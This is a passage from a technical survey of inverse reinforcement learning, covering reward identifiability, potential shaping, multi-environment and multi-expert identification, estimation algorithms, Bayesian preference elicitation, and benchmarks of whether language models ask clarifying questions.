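Skalse and colleagues' results describe the ambiguity that remains after unlimited data, but not how quickly each source reduces ambiguity to that level. A source that adds nothing in the limit may still speed up learning, as demonstrations did in the simulations by Jeon and colleagues.

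### When the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues' strongest negative result concerns a reward function learned in one environment and used in another. If a state and action have different transition probabilities in the two environments, then for any number, some reward function gives the same action values as the true one in the old environment and has that number as its average reward for that state and action in the new one. A single reward function can do this for every changed state and action at once.

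Suppose a stiff door opens on half of all attempts, and neither getting through nor finding it stuck carries any reward. A reward of c for getting through and −c for finding it stuck also averages zero, so it produces the same action values and the same behaviour. If the hinges wear slightly and the door opens only 49 percent of the time, the average becomes 0.49c − 0.51c, or −0.02c. With c at −50, each attempt appears to be worth 1, and with c at −5,000, it appears to be worth 100. Because c can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the door can make an attempt appear to be worth any amount.

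The theorem covers action values and everything an analyst could compute from them, including all the kinds of behaviour in the table. It doesn't cover comparisons of clips, because a judge who sees the door open in one clip and stick in another can reveal the reward for each outcome.

The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If they depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and action values determine the rewards uniquely. Behaviour still does not determine the potentials, and that ambiguity is enough to cause the locked-door problem.

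Once the door is locked, the two ways of writing rewards fail differently. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the agent still gets the 9 for moving, even though the push leaves it in A. If the reward can also depend on the next state, shaping alone causes no error, because a push that leads from A back to A has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, which is correct. But nobody pushed a locked door in the old environment, so the data are consistent with any reward for doing so. The analyst must either assume that a push has the same reward wherever it leads or accept that its reward after the change is unknown.

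Skalse and colleagues conclude that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that data from two sufficiently different environments can determine state-action rewards up to a constant.

### Continuous spaces and limited data

The count of free numbers was for a finite list of states, but bank balances and steering angles vary continuously. Kang states the shaping result for continuous states with a finite set of actions. The potential is then a function over the state space, so infinitely many numbers stay free.

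Analysts usually avoid this by describing the reward with a few weighted features, such as travel time and tolls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps. They show how to find the combinations of weights that behaviour can't determine. For a combination w, compute

(1/σ) E[ ( Σ A_w(s, a) )² ]

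where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. A_w(s, a) is the difference that choosing action a makes to the expected future total of those features, compared with the person's average choice in that state. If the result is zero, nothing the person does affects that total, and their behaviour can't reveal how much they care about it. For example, if every route to work crosses the same bridge, a commuter's routes can't show whether they mind crossing it.

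The combinations of weights that behaviour can't determine are the same whatever the true weights are, so an analyst who knows how the environment works can use a guess at the weights to find them before collecting any data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if there are no such combinations, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. A hundred times as many demonstrations would then cut the error itself to about a tenth. Their measure of error counts a mistake more heavily the more it affects behaviour. When the model is correct and each action has only one possible result in a given state, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

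Other questions can be answered even though the reward function can't be determined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of each choice probability as a stand-in for the reward. In the two rooms, this gives −0.66 for staying in A, −0.72 for moving from A and −0.21 for staying in B. With these stand-ins, staying in A forever is worth −6.64, while moving to B and staying there is worth −2.64. The difference is 4, the same as between the true values, 5 and 9. This works because shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, which cancels when we compare two policies.

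The comparison is valid only if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. If γ were 0.5, the two policies would be equally good under the true rewards, but moving to B would be better by 8 under the shaped rewards.

Rewards inferred from behaviour are safer to use when an option is removed than when it leads somewhere different. Van der Laan and colleagues show that behaviour is enough to predict how the same softmax chooser would act with fewer actions available. If someone bricked up the door, removing the option to move from A, the true and shaped rewards would both predict that the person stays in A. The shaped rewards lead to a bad plan when the door is locked because the person can still push it, but pushing no longer leads out of A.

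Van der Laan and colleagues also provide margins of error for these comparisons. Classical econometric methods do too, but they usually require the analyst to have chosen the right formula for the reward. Flexible machine-learning methods don't need such a formula, but they generally don't provide valid margins. The new method lets the analyst estimate the choice probabilities with almost any machine-learning model, then corrects the resulting bias. Its margins are valid for large samples if the estimates improve fast enough with more data, no action is too rare, and the softmax model and discount factor are correct.

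The method can put margins of error around the rewards themselves if the analyst first fixes the average reward in each state, for instance by setting one action's reward to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward function of this form fits any softmax behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Both are right, as the two rooms show. If the analyst sets the reward for moving to zero in both rooms, the method recovers the true rewards. If the analyst instead sets the reward for staying to zero, moving from A appears to be worth 4. An agent that relied on this estimate would push on the locked door forever, and more data would not correct the error, because it would only narrow the margin around 4.

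## Removing ambiguity with more environments, more people or more assumptions

In the two-room example, the shaped rewards fitted the person's behaviour perfectly until someone locked the door. An analyst who can keep watching after that can use the lock to find the right rewards. Staying in room A and pushing on the locked door now both leave the person in A, so their future is the same either way and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. With σ at 1, someone with the true rewards stays 62 percent of the time, while someone with the shaped rewards pushes on the door more than 99.9 percent of the time, so a handful of choices would show which rewards are wrong.

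### Two environments

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the analyst knows how a softmax chooser behaves under transition probabilities T and discount factor γ, and also under T̃ and γ̃, and that the reward function is the same both times. Any reward function that fits the first record differs from the true one only by potential shaping. The same holds for the second record, perhaps with a different potential. A wrong reward function therefore fits both records only if two potentials, w and w̃, change the rewards in exactly the same way:

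w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′), for every state s and action a

Constant potentials always solve these equations. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution makes w or w̃ constant. In that case, either the two records determine the reward function up to an added constant, or no single reward function fits both.

The two rooms give four equations. Suppose the lock works from both sides and γ stays at 0.9.

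| Action | Door open | Door locked | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | w(A) − 0.9w(A) | w̃(A) − 0.9w̃(A) | w(A) = w̃(A) |
| Move from A | w(A) − 0.9w(B) | w̃(A) − 0.9w̃(A) | w(B) = w̃(A) |
| Stay in B | w(B) − 0.9w(B) | w̃(B) − 0.9w̃(B) | w(B) = w̃(B) |
| Move from B | w(B) − 0.9w(A) | w̃(B) − 0.9w̃(B) | w(A) = w̃(B) |

The potential must be the same in A and B, which rules out the potential of 0 in A and 10 in B that caused the trouble.

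The analyst can also recover the rewards step by step. When the door is locked, the log-odds of staying in A are 0.5, so staying there is worth 0.5 more than moving. When it is open, they fall to 0.06. The drop of 0.44 is 0.9 times the extra value of being in B, which must therefore be about 0.49. Behaviour in B provides a check, because the log-odds of staying there rise from 1 to 1.44 when the door opens, which gives 0.49 again. If the two estimates had differed, no single reward function would have fitted, and the analyst would know that some assumption had failed. For example, the person might have changed their mind between the two records.

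The environments also have to differ enough. Suppose that instead of locking the door, someone damages it so that it jams on one attempt in 100. This still satisfies the condition, but the person would stay in A 51.5 percent of the time under the true rewards and 51.2 percent under the shaped rewards. Telling these apart would take roughly 100,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are this close to redundant, small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the inferred reward.

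Observing agents with different discount factors can replace observing them in different environments. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues first tried to infer rewards from the behaviour of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. Their program reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but got the rewards wrong. When they added an agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

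A deadline can have a similar effect, even with one person in one environment. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the person's choices reveal the immediate rewards. Choices on earlier steps show how the person compares the states they could end up in. If the person starts in A and has to leave after two steps, their behaviour determines all the rewards in the two rooms up to a constant. This works only if the rewards stay the same throughout and the analyst knows what the person gets at the end.

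A new payday gives the rent assistant a second environment. If the employer moves payday from the 28th to the 18th, a user who was waiting for the salary will start paying on the 20th, but a user who likes a cushion may well keep waiting. The comparison works only if the user has noticed the change and still wants the same things. A pay rise at the same time, for example, could change how much of a cushion they want.

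### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design environments doesn't have to wait for a useful change to happen by chance. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity they can't. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way rewards are written down. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which behavior is best in any environment, and a constant reward function is consistent with any behavior. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because nobody has yet observed the person in an environment that would resolve it.

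Amin and Singh show how to remove experimental ambiguity quickly when the person always acts optimally, rewards depend only on the state, and the experimenter can set any transition probabilities. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the person stay or switch to the other state in the pair. Each such environment halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts each state's α after each choice, for all the states at once, to find the value at which the person is indifferent. That value gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

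The number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error on that scale. With 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to adjust the gambles.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control over another person's surroundings. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make a step to the left carry the mouse to the far corner. For such cases they propose a greedy rule: pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions, whatever the subject does. It needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best possible strategy to rule out almost as much, with a shortfall of no more than 1 percent of the total volume.

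They tested the idea on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method they found still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. Moving the walls can reveal preferences that don't show up in a single maze. For example, an agent that always heads for square x may also like square y a little, which becomes clear if it goes to y when new walls put x eleven steps away and y only four.

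### Watching several people

Analysts who can't change the environment can sometimes find people who already live in different ones. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into a test a computer can run. The analyst writes the equations as a matrix and computes its rank, the number of non-redundant equations. For n states and two people with the same rewards, the behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In the two rooms, n is 2 and the rank is 3, as required.

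The test uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so the analyst can run it before collecting any behaviour. Errors in the transition probabilities can make redundant equations look independent, however. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value, a measure of how far the equations are from redundancy, to exceed

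ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where k is the number of actions and ε limits the error in each transition matrix. With two actions and discount factors of 0.9, the value must be more than 1.8 times the error.

Observing two people who differ only in their discount factors determines the rewards only if their actions also have sufficiently different effects. A patient and an impatient person are enough to determine the rewards in the two rooms when the door is open, but when it is locked, their patience doesn't affect what they do, so comparing them adds no information.

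These results assume that the analyst knows how much each person discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies people who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. According to Rawat and Rust, it shows that these people's behaviour can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. This can't be true in every environment, because in the two rooms, two people's behaviour provides only four independent probabilities for five unknowns: three differences between rewards and two discount factors.

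Rolland and colleagues prove that in any environment with an *exogenous* variable, some rewards stay hidden however many people the analyst watches. An exogenous variable, such as the weather, changes in ways that depend neither on what people do nor on the rest of the state. Someone who loves sunshine and someone who doesn't care about it may behave identically everywhere, because neither can change the weather. The distant stranger in Wentworth's argument poses the same problem, and this case matters for the same reason if a machine can affect what the person could not.

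An analyst who can't recover the reward function may still be able to plan well. Rewards learned from one set of environments are good enough for a new one exactly when watching an expert in the new one would rule out no more reward functions. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents crossing a windy grid and watched four experts who faced different wind patterns. They couldn't recover the reward function, and watching more experts added nothing, but they could compute the best policy for a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

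The hardest condition to meet is that everyone has the same rewards. This is plausible for warehouse robots built to one specification, or for firms that all maximise profit, but not for two people paying rent, one of whom may hate being in debt. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose circumstances change, which avoids comparing people but requires enough data from before and after each change.

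### Assumptions in place of data

When no second environment is available, the analyst can assume something about the rewards instead. Econometricians often choose an *anchor action* in each state and treat its reward as known. This supplies one number per state, exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined. If a* is the anchor action in state s, then

V(s) = r(s, a*) + γ E[V(s′)] − σ log π(a*|s)

This gives one linear equation per state. Solving them gives the value of every state, and the remaining rewards follow from the choice probabilities.

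The analyst has to be right about how the anchor's reward varies from state to state, but not about its overall level. If the reward is really 3 in every state and the analyst sets it to 0, all the inferred rewards are too low by 3, which doesn't change anyone's behaviour. In the two rooms, moving is a good anchor because it is worth 0 in both. Setting the reward for staying to 0 made moving from A appear to be worth 4, because the true reward for staying differs between the rooms. The resulting rewards fit the person's behaviour perfectly while the door is open, but once it is locked, they predict that the person will push on it 98 percent of the time instead of the true 38 percent.

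Choosing a good anchor therefore requires knowledge of the situation. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of serialised fiction readers, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, now or later, which is reasonable for fiction. "Do nothing" would be a worse anchor for the rent assistant, since waiting probably feels different when the account is nearly empty.

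Another option is to assume that rewards depend on the state and not on the action. Behaviour can contradict this assumption. If reward depended only on the room, the person would be equally likely to choose B next from either room, because the door gives them the same two options in both. But they choose B 49 percent of the time from A and 81 percent from B, so no such reward function fits.

When one does fit, Cao and colleagues show that it is unique up to a constant if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In environments without chance, this means that chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if a person could reach either of them in one step from the same state.

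Rewards of this kind can transfer well. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. The ant learned to crawl when trained on a reward that had been separated from the old body's dynamics, but failed completely when trained by an imitation method that didn't separate the two.

But a good fit doesn't prove that actions carry no reward of their own. The two users described earlier behaved identically, one because they hated being overdrawn and the other because they hated paying early. If we assume that only states matter, we will choose the first explanation for both users.

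Describing rewards by a few known features can help more. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, the rank was 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, two environments determined all three weights exactly. This approach is feasible when the features are known from accounting or physics, but if the list leaves out something the person cares about, the weights may partly reflect the missing feature.

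The problem is harder when rewards change over time, because every step then has its own ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider two ways to narrow the possibilities. One is to assume *sparsity* and look for the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping one reward function for as long as it fits and then starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. There may still be more than one answer, because a reward function that lasts for only one step is as ambiguous as before.

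The method also needs a lot of data. On a grid of 25 squares with five changes in 50 steps, it found all five changes when given 8 million demonstrations. It found 3.5 on average with 1 million, and only about one with 200,000. Too few demonstrations can therefore make a person's wishes look more stable than they are.

Under a *low-rank* assumption, the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few features, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. To look for such a mixture, Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the singular values of a table with one column of rewards per step. In their simulation, an agent's interest in water and in going home varied over time. The inferred rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour on two altered grids and did better than two earlier methods. However, the true rewards did consist of two features, so the simulation tested the method only in a case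 where its assumption was correct.

### Why a unique answer can still be wrong

All these methods rely on an observation model to infer differences in value from behaviour. If that model is wrong about people's mistakes, adding a second environment can narrow the possible answers to a single wrong one.

Suppose the person in the two rooms never realises that the door is locked and puts every failed push down to bad luck. They still stay in A 51 percent of the time. The analyst assumes they know about the lock and, since pushing leads nowhere, concludes that they like pushing on the door almost as much as staying put, with a difference of only 0.06 instead of 0.5. The two environments are value-distinguishing, and one reward function, unique up to a constant, fits both records perfectly. The check that compares the two rooms also passes. When the person learns about the lock, they will stay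 62 percent of the time, but the inferred rewards still predict 51 percent.

Sometimes an analyst can detect a wrong model because no single reward function fits the person's behavior in every environment. Even then, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the person was mistaken, the discount factor was wrong or the person's wishes had changed. Other errors can't be detected this way. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want but behaves like an ordinary person in every environment.

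Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the softmax model. Their results also hold for a broader family of choice rules, in which another strongly convex function replaces entropy, but the analyst still has to know which rule the person follows.

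## Computing the estimate and choosing the next question

Once an analyst has an observation model and enough assumptions to single out one reward function, the remaining step is to compute it. Most methods search for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The value of an action depends on everything that may follow it, so testing even one candidate means working out how a person with those rewards would plan. The methods differ mainly in how often they repeat this calculation.

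### Fitting rewards to a record

In the two-room example, the person stays 51 percent of the time when in room A and 81 percent of the time when in room B. Suppose the analyst knows that moving has a reward of 0 and wants to find r_A and r_B, the rewards for staying in each room. The true values are r_A = 0.5 and r_B = 1.

John Rust's *nested fixed point* method puts one loop inside another. The outer loop tries values for r_A and r_B. The inner loop computes the value of being in each room under those rewards, which gives the softmax probability of each action and therefore the probability of the whole record. The outer loop then adjusts the rewards to make the record more probable. If both rewards start at 0, the model predicts that the person stays half the time in either room. This is far too low for B, so the search continues until it reaches r_A = 0.5 and r_B = 1.

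The inner loop takes most of the computation. The simplest version repeatedly updates the value of every state, and each round multiplies the error by the discount factor, γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and about 4,600 if it is 0.999. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but as Rawat and Rust explain, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. With 1,000 states, each round takes roughly a billion operations for every proposal. In return, the overall estimation method makes the best possible use of a large dataset if the model is correct.

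The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to skip the inner loop in 1993. Their *conditional choice probability* method relies on the fact that the record already shows how the person behaves. The analyst first counts how often the person takes each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to work out what each action leads to. In room A, staying instead of moving leads to about 1.65 more stays in A and 1.03 fewer stays in B over the person's future, with later stays discounted. It also adds 0.26 from the unseen reasons behind later choices. With σ at 1, these differences must add up to the log-odds of staying, and the same goes for room B:

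Room A: 0.06 = 1.65 r_A − 1.03 r_B + 0.26

Room B: 1.44 = −0.65 r_A + 2.03 r_B − 0.26

The solution is 0.5 and 1, apart from rounding, and the analyst found it without solving the person's planning problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the method solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once and then fits the weights as if each choice stood alone.

However, errors in the counted frequencies carry over into every later step. If a short record contains ten visits to B and the person stays every time, the estimated log-odds of staying are infinite. To reduce these errors, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed in 2002 using the estimated rewards to compute new choice probabilities, replacing the counted frequencies with them, and repeating the process. If the estimates converge, they match those from fitting the choices with the nested fixed point method, usually with less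 computation.

Both methods also need the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a newer version by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt that learns directly from the observed moves between states what each action leads to. It is less precise when the analyst knows the right formula for the transitions, but it avoids the errors a wrong formula would cause.

None of these methods removes the ambiguity in the rewards. Without the assumption that moving is worth 0, the program would still return an answer, but that answer could depend on where the search began.

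### Observed minus predicted

Machine-learning researchers arrived at much the same calculation through *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. The method considers every policy that would produce the same average feature totals as the observed behaviour, and picks the one with the highest entropy. Rawat and Rust show that this is the softmax policy that an economist would find by maximising the likelihood. To improve a weight, the program compares two totals:

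gradient = feature count observed − feature count predicted

If the person crosses toll bridges less often than the model predicts, the program lowers the weight on toll bridges.

In the two rooms, the features are stays in A and stays in B. Starting from A, the person makes 1.98 discounted stays in A and 4.98 in B. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 2.75 and 2.25, so the gradient is −0.77 for A and +2.73 for B. The first step correctly raises the reward for staying in B, but it lowers the reward for staying in A, whose true value is positive. At this point, the model can explain the person's absence from A only as a dislike of A. If the weight on B rises to 1 while the weight on A is 0, the model predicts only 0.96 stays in A. The gradient for A is then positive, so the program starts to correct the error by raising the weight on A.

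Each update requires a backward pass to compute state values and a forward pass to predict the counts, so the method takes about as much computation as the nested fixed point method. The basic version also needs a complete list of states. For robots that move continuously, later versions estimate the predicted counts from sampled movements and only partly re-solve the planning problem between updates.

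### The Google Maps route model

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how researchers used 110 million trips to fit the route model mentioned earlier, which has 360 million parameters. The states are about 200 million stretches of road, and the actions are turns. The researchers divided the world into regions, fitted a separate model to each, and merged stretches of road that had only one way out. To save time, they used softmax planning for only the first ten steps of a route and the single best path after that. This method trained 70 percent faster than the maximum-entropy method and matched slightly more routes. Even so, the final driving model took 1.4 years of GPU time.

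The reported gain of 16 to 24 percent in route quality is the relative increase in *exact matches*, which are test trips where the model's best route is the one the traveller took from start to finish. The baseline is the fastest route after hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or about 16 percent in relative terms. The 24 percent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

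An exact match shows that the model predicted the route, not that the traveller was happy with it. Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so some travellers probably took a route because the app suggested it.

Most of the parameters are adjustments to individual stretches of road, and some have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for the gated stretch. The bonus compensates for the map's mistake, so it improves predictions while the mistake remains. If somebody fixed the map but kept the bonus, the model would send people through the gate too often.

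### Keeping more than one answer

A single best estimate is enough for suggesting a route, but an assistant choosing what to ask needs a posterior, because it also has to account for the other answers that are still plausible.

An assistant starts out thinking a user is equally likely to value option A at 1 more than option B or at 1 less. The user then picks A three times. In the softmax model, each of these choices multiplies the odds that the user prefers A by e^β. If β is 1, the odds after three choices are about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If β is 0.5, they are about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. An assistant that assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.5 will therefore be wrong nearly four times as often as it expects after three such choices.

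With dozens of unknown weights, there are too many hypotheses to list. A common solution is to draw a few hundred reward functions from the prior and assign them equal probabilities. The program then updates these probabilities after each answer, just as it would with two hypotheses.

After many answers, a few samples carry almost all the weight. The *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how evenly the weight is spread. If one of 200 samples has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is only about four. When it is low, the program can copy the heavy samples, drop the light ones and shift each copy slightly. It is more likely to keep a shift if the shifted sample fits all the earlier answers better.

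Updating weights takes little computation for one-off choices, but for behaviour that unfolds over time, the program must solve the planning problem for every new sample. Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian method also requires this, because it explores the posterior by proposing one changed reward function after another.

The prior matters most during the first few questions, and a language model can supply one. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates a user's likely trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for a feature, and a program turns these estimates into a prior over the weights. Across seven datasets, this prior was worth about as much as data from 6 to 40 surveyed users. Most of its value came from the model's knowledge of the task, and little came from information about the individual. The uncertainty ranges the model gave were far too narrow, which would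 make the assistant slow to revise its estimate as the user answers questions.

People can also correct an estimate if they can read it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model named about ten ways the options in a set of choices differed, such as how emotional a film is. After a participant chose a film, the program displayed what it would infer, for example that they love emotional films, and the participant could edit the statement. The program then fitted weights to both the choices and the edits. In two preregistered experiments with 450 and 449 people, estimates restricted to the named differences predicted new choices better than estimates restricted to random ones. The edits improved accuracy further.

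### Expected information gain

With a posterior, an assistant can calculate how much it should expect to learn from a question before asking it. Uncertainty is measured by entropy in bits, and two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. The *expected information gain* of a question is

entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Let β be 1, and let each question ask the user to pick one of two options:

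| Gap in utility under the two hypotheses | Probability of the favoured hypothesis after one answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| +3 and −3 | 0.95 | 0.72 bits |
| +2 and +2 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The best question is one for which the hypotheses predict very different answers. If they all predict the same answer with the same probability, the user's reply won't help distinguish them, however much the user cares about the question. In the rent case, the assistant should therefore ask about a month when the salary comes early rather than an ordinary one.

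The calculation depends on every assumption in the observation model. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, the question in the first row yields only 0.04 bits. An omitted hypothesis contributes nothing to any question's expected gain, so the assistant has no reason to ask about it.

Information gain in bits can also count uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice. If a user has thousands of dollars in the account, whether they want a cushion of $400 or $450 makes no difference to this month's rent. An assistant can avoid such questions by measuring its uncertainty about which option is best rather than about the weights. Even then, the gain doesn't measure whether an answer is worth interrupting someone for.

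### Letting a language model do the talking

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines these calculations with a language model to recommend investment portfolios. The system keeps 200 weighted samples of how much an investor cares about things like risk, fees and income, starting from a prior based on a US survey of investors. It can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two concerns matters more, or confirm a firm rule such as a limit on risk. A program scores the candidate questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, with some corrections, and the language model phrases the highest-scoring one. The language model also turns free-text answers into evidence about the investor's priorities and suggests concerns missing from the list.

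Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five investors simulated by Claude Sonnet 5, with 75 portfolios to choose from and 50 runs per investor. They compared it with two earlier Bayesian systems, OPEN and PEBOL, and with simpler versions of itself. The table gives the average regret after a number of questions.

| Questions | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
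| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Most of the early advantage comes from the prior and the search for missing concerns, since the version limited to comparisons does almost as well after five questions. The full system's regret then doubles between the fifth and fifteenth questions. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a rarely used type look informative but worsen an estimate that was already good. If the observation models were right, extra answers shouldn't make recommendations worse on average, so the likelihoods for some of these question types are probably wrong. GUIDE normally stops once its estimate has settled, which would prevent some of this increase in regret.

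The comparison with ordinary language models was closer. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, which asked their own questions without an explicit posterior, sometimes reached their lowest regret about as quickly as GUIDE. The simulated investors' utilities were also weighted sums of portfolio features, the form GUIDE assumes, and real investors may not fit that form as well.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks a few questions and writes down a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold," instead of keeping probabilities. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions.

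On three sets of household tasks with invented user profiles, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83, 48 and 67 percent of the time. It had the highest average of nine methods on all three, though its lead on the first was only half a point. It also made up to 96 percent fewer calls to a language model than a method that learns from every correction. In a study with 30 people, it scored 84 percent on familiar kinds of kitchen task, against 70 percent for a method that kept the raw conversation instead of rules. On unfamiliar tasks the two scored nearly the same, at 87 and 85 percent.

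Rules are easy for a user to read and correct, and other language models could often use them unchanged. But a list of rules doesn't show which alternatives are still open. "Pay the rent at the last moment" would pass CLIPR's check in every ordinary month, and the assistant would have no sign from the list that an early salary might change the answer.

### Whether models ask without being told

GUIDE and CLIPR are designed to ask questions. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models would ask them on their own. In their motivating example, a customer expects a bank's chatbot to schedule a rent payment for later on a credit card, but the chatbot pays the rent at once and triggers overdraft fees.

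The test used 500 planning problems on tasks such as stacking blocks and steering rovers. In each one, a simulated user had several goals but had told the robot only some of them, and was also mistaken about the starting situation. The model saw the user's plan and had to name every goal. None of the models asked a question. The best result was from Qwen3.5-27B, which got 52 percent of the rover problems fully correct. Gemma-4-26B got 13 percent of the blocks problems fully correct.

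When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, Gemma's score on the blocks rose to 42 percent, but Qwen's score on the rovers fell to 37 percent. Another language model played the user, and it sometimes listed the goals outright or added false information. After asking questions, both models were also more likely to name goals that the user didn't have.

The absence of unprompted questions is weak evidence about assistants in general, because the instructions told the models to name the goals, which made a question an odd reply, and all the models were small open ones. But larger models also rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with several possible meanings. Most of the models identified the majority of these questions as ambiguous when asked to judge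 them, but none requested clarification more than about 5 percent of the time when asked to answer them.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions on office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But how often a model asks is weak evidence of whether it asks the right thing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by removing three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The models could ask for these facts, but often discovered that one was missing only after starting work.

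With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39 percent, which was the best result. It found 61 percent of the missing facts, and 54 percent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 asked equally relevant questions but found only 23 percent of the missing facts. On the programming tasks, no model solved 10 percent.

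Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding missing facts without asking irrelevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. But the improvement may be incomplete. The assistants in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) were trained to ask about details missing from image requests, and they still tended to stop before using all the questions they were allowed.

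The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated people of different ages and backgrounds rewrote 74 computer tasks in their own words, often leaving requirements out. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 69 percent with the original instructions to 44 percent with the rewritten ones. The models could ask up to five questions per run, but only 24 percent of the 609 questions they asked were about something the user had left out.

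Forcing GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, to ask a question didn't recover the loss. Some of the loss came from the scoring, because 11 percent of the runs that lost points ended where the user had told the agent to stop. In another 60 percent, the agent acted on what the user had said but still got a requirement wrong, so even perfect questions would probably have recovered only part of the loss.

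## Recovering hidden factors when nobody has named them

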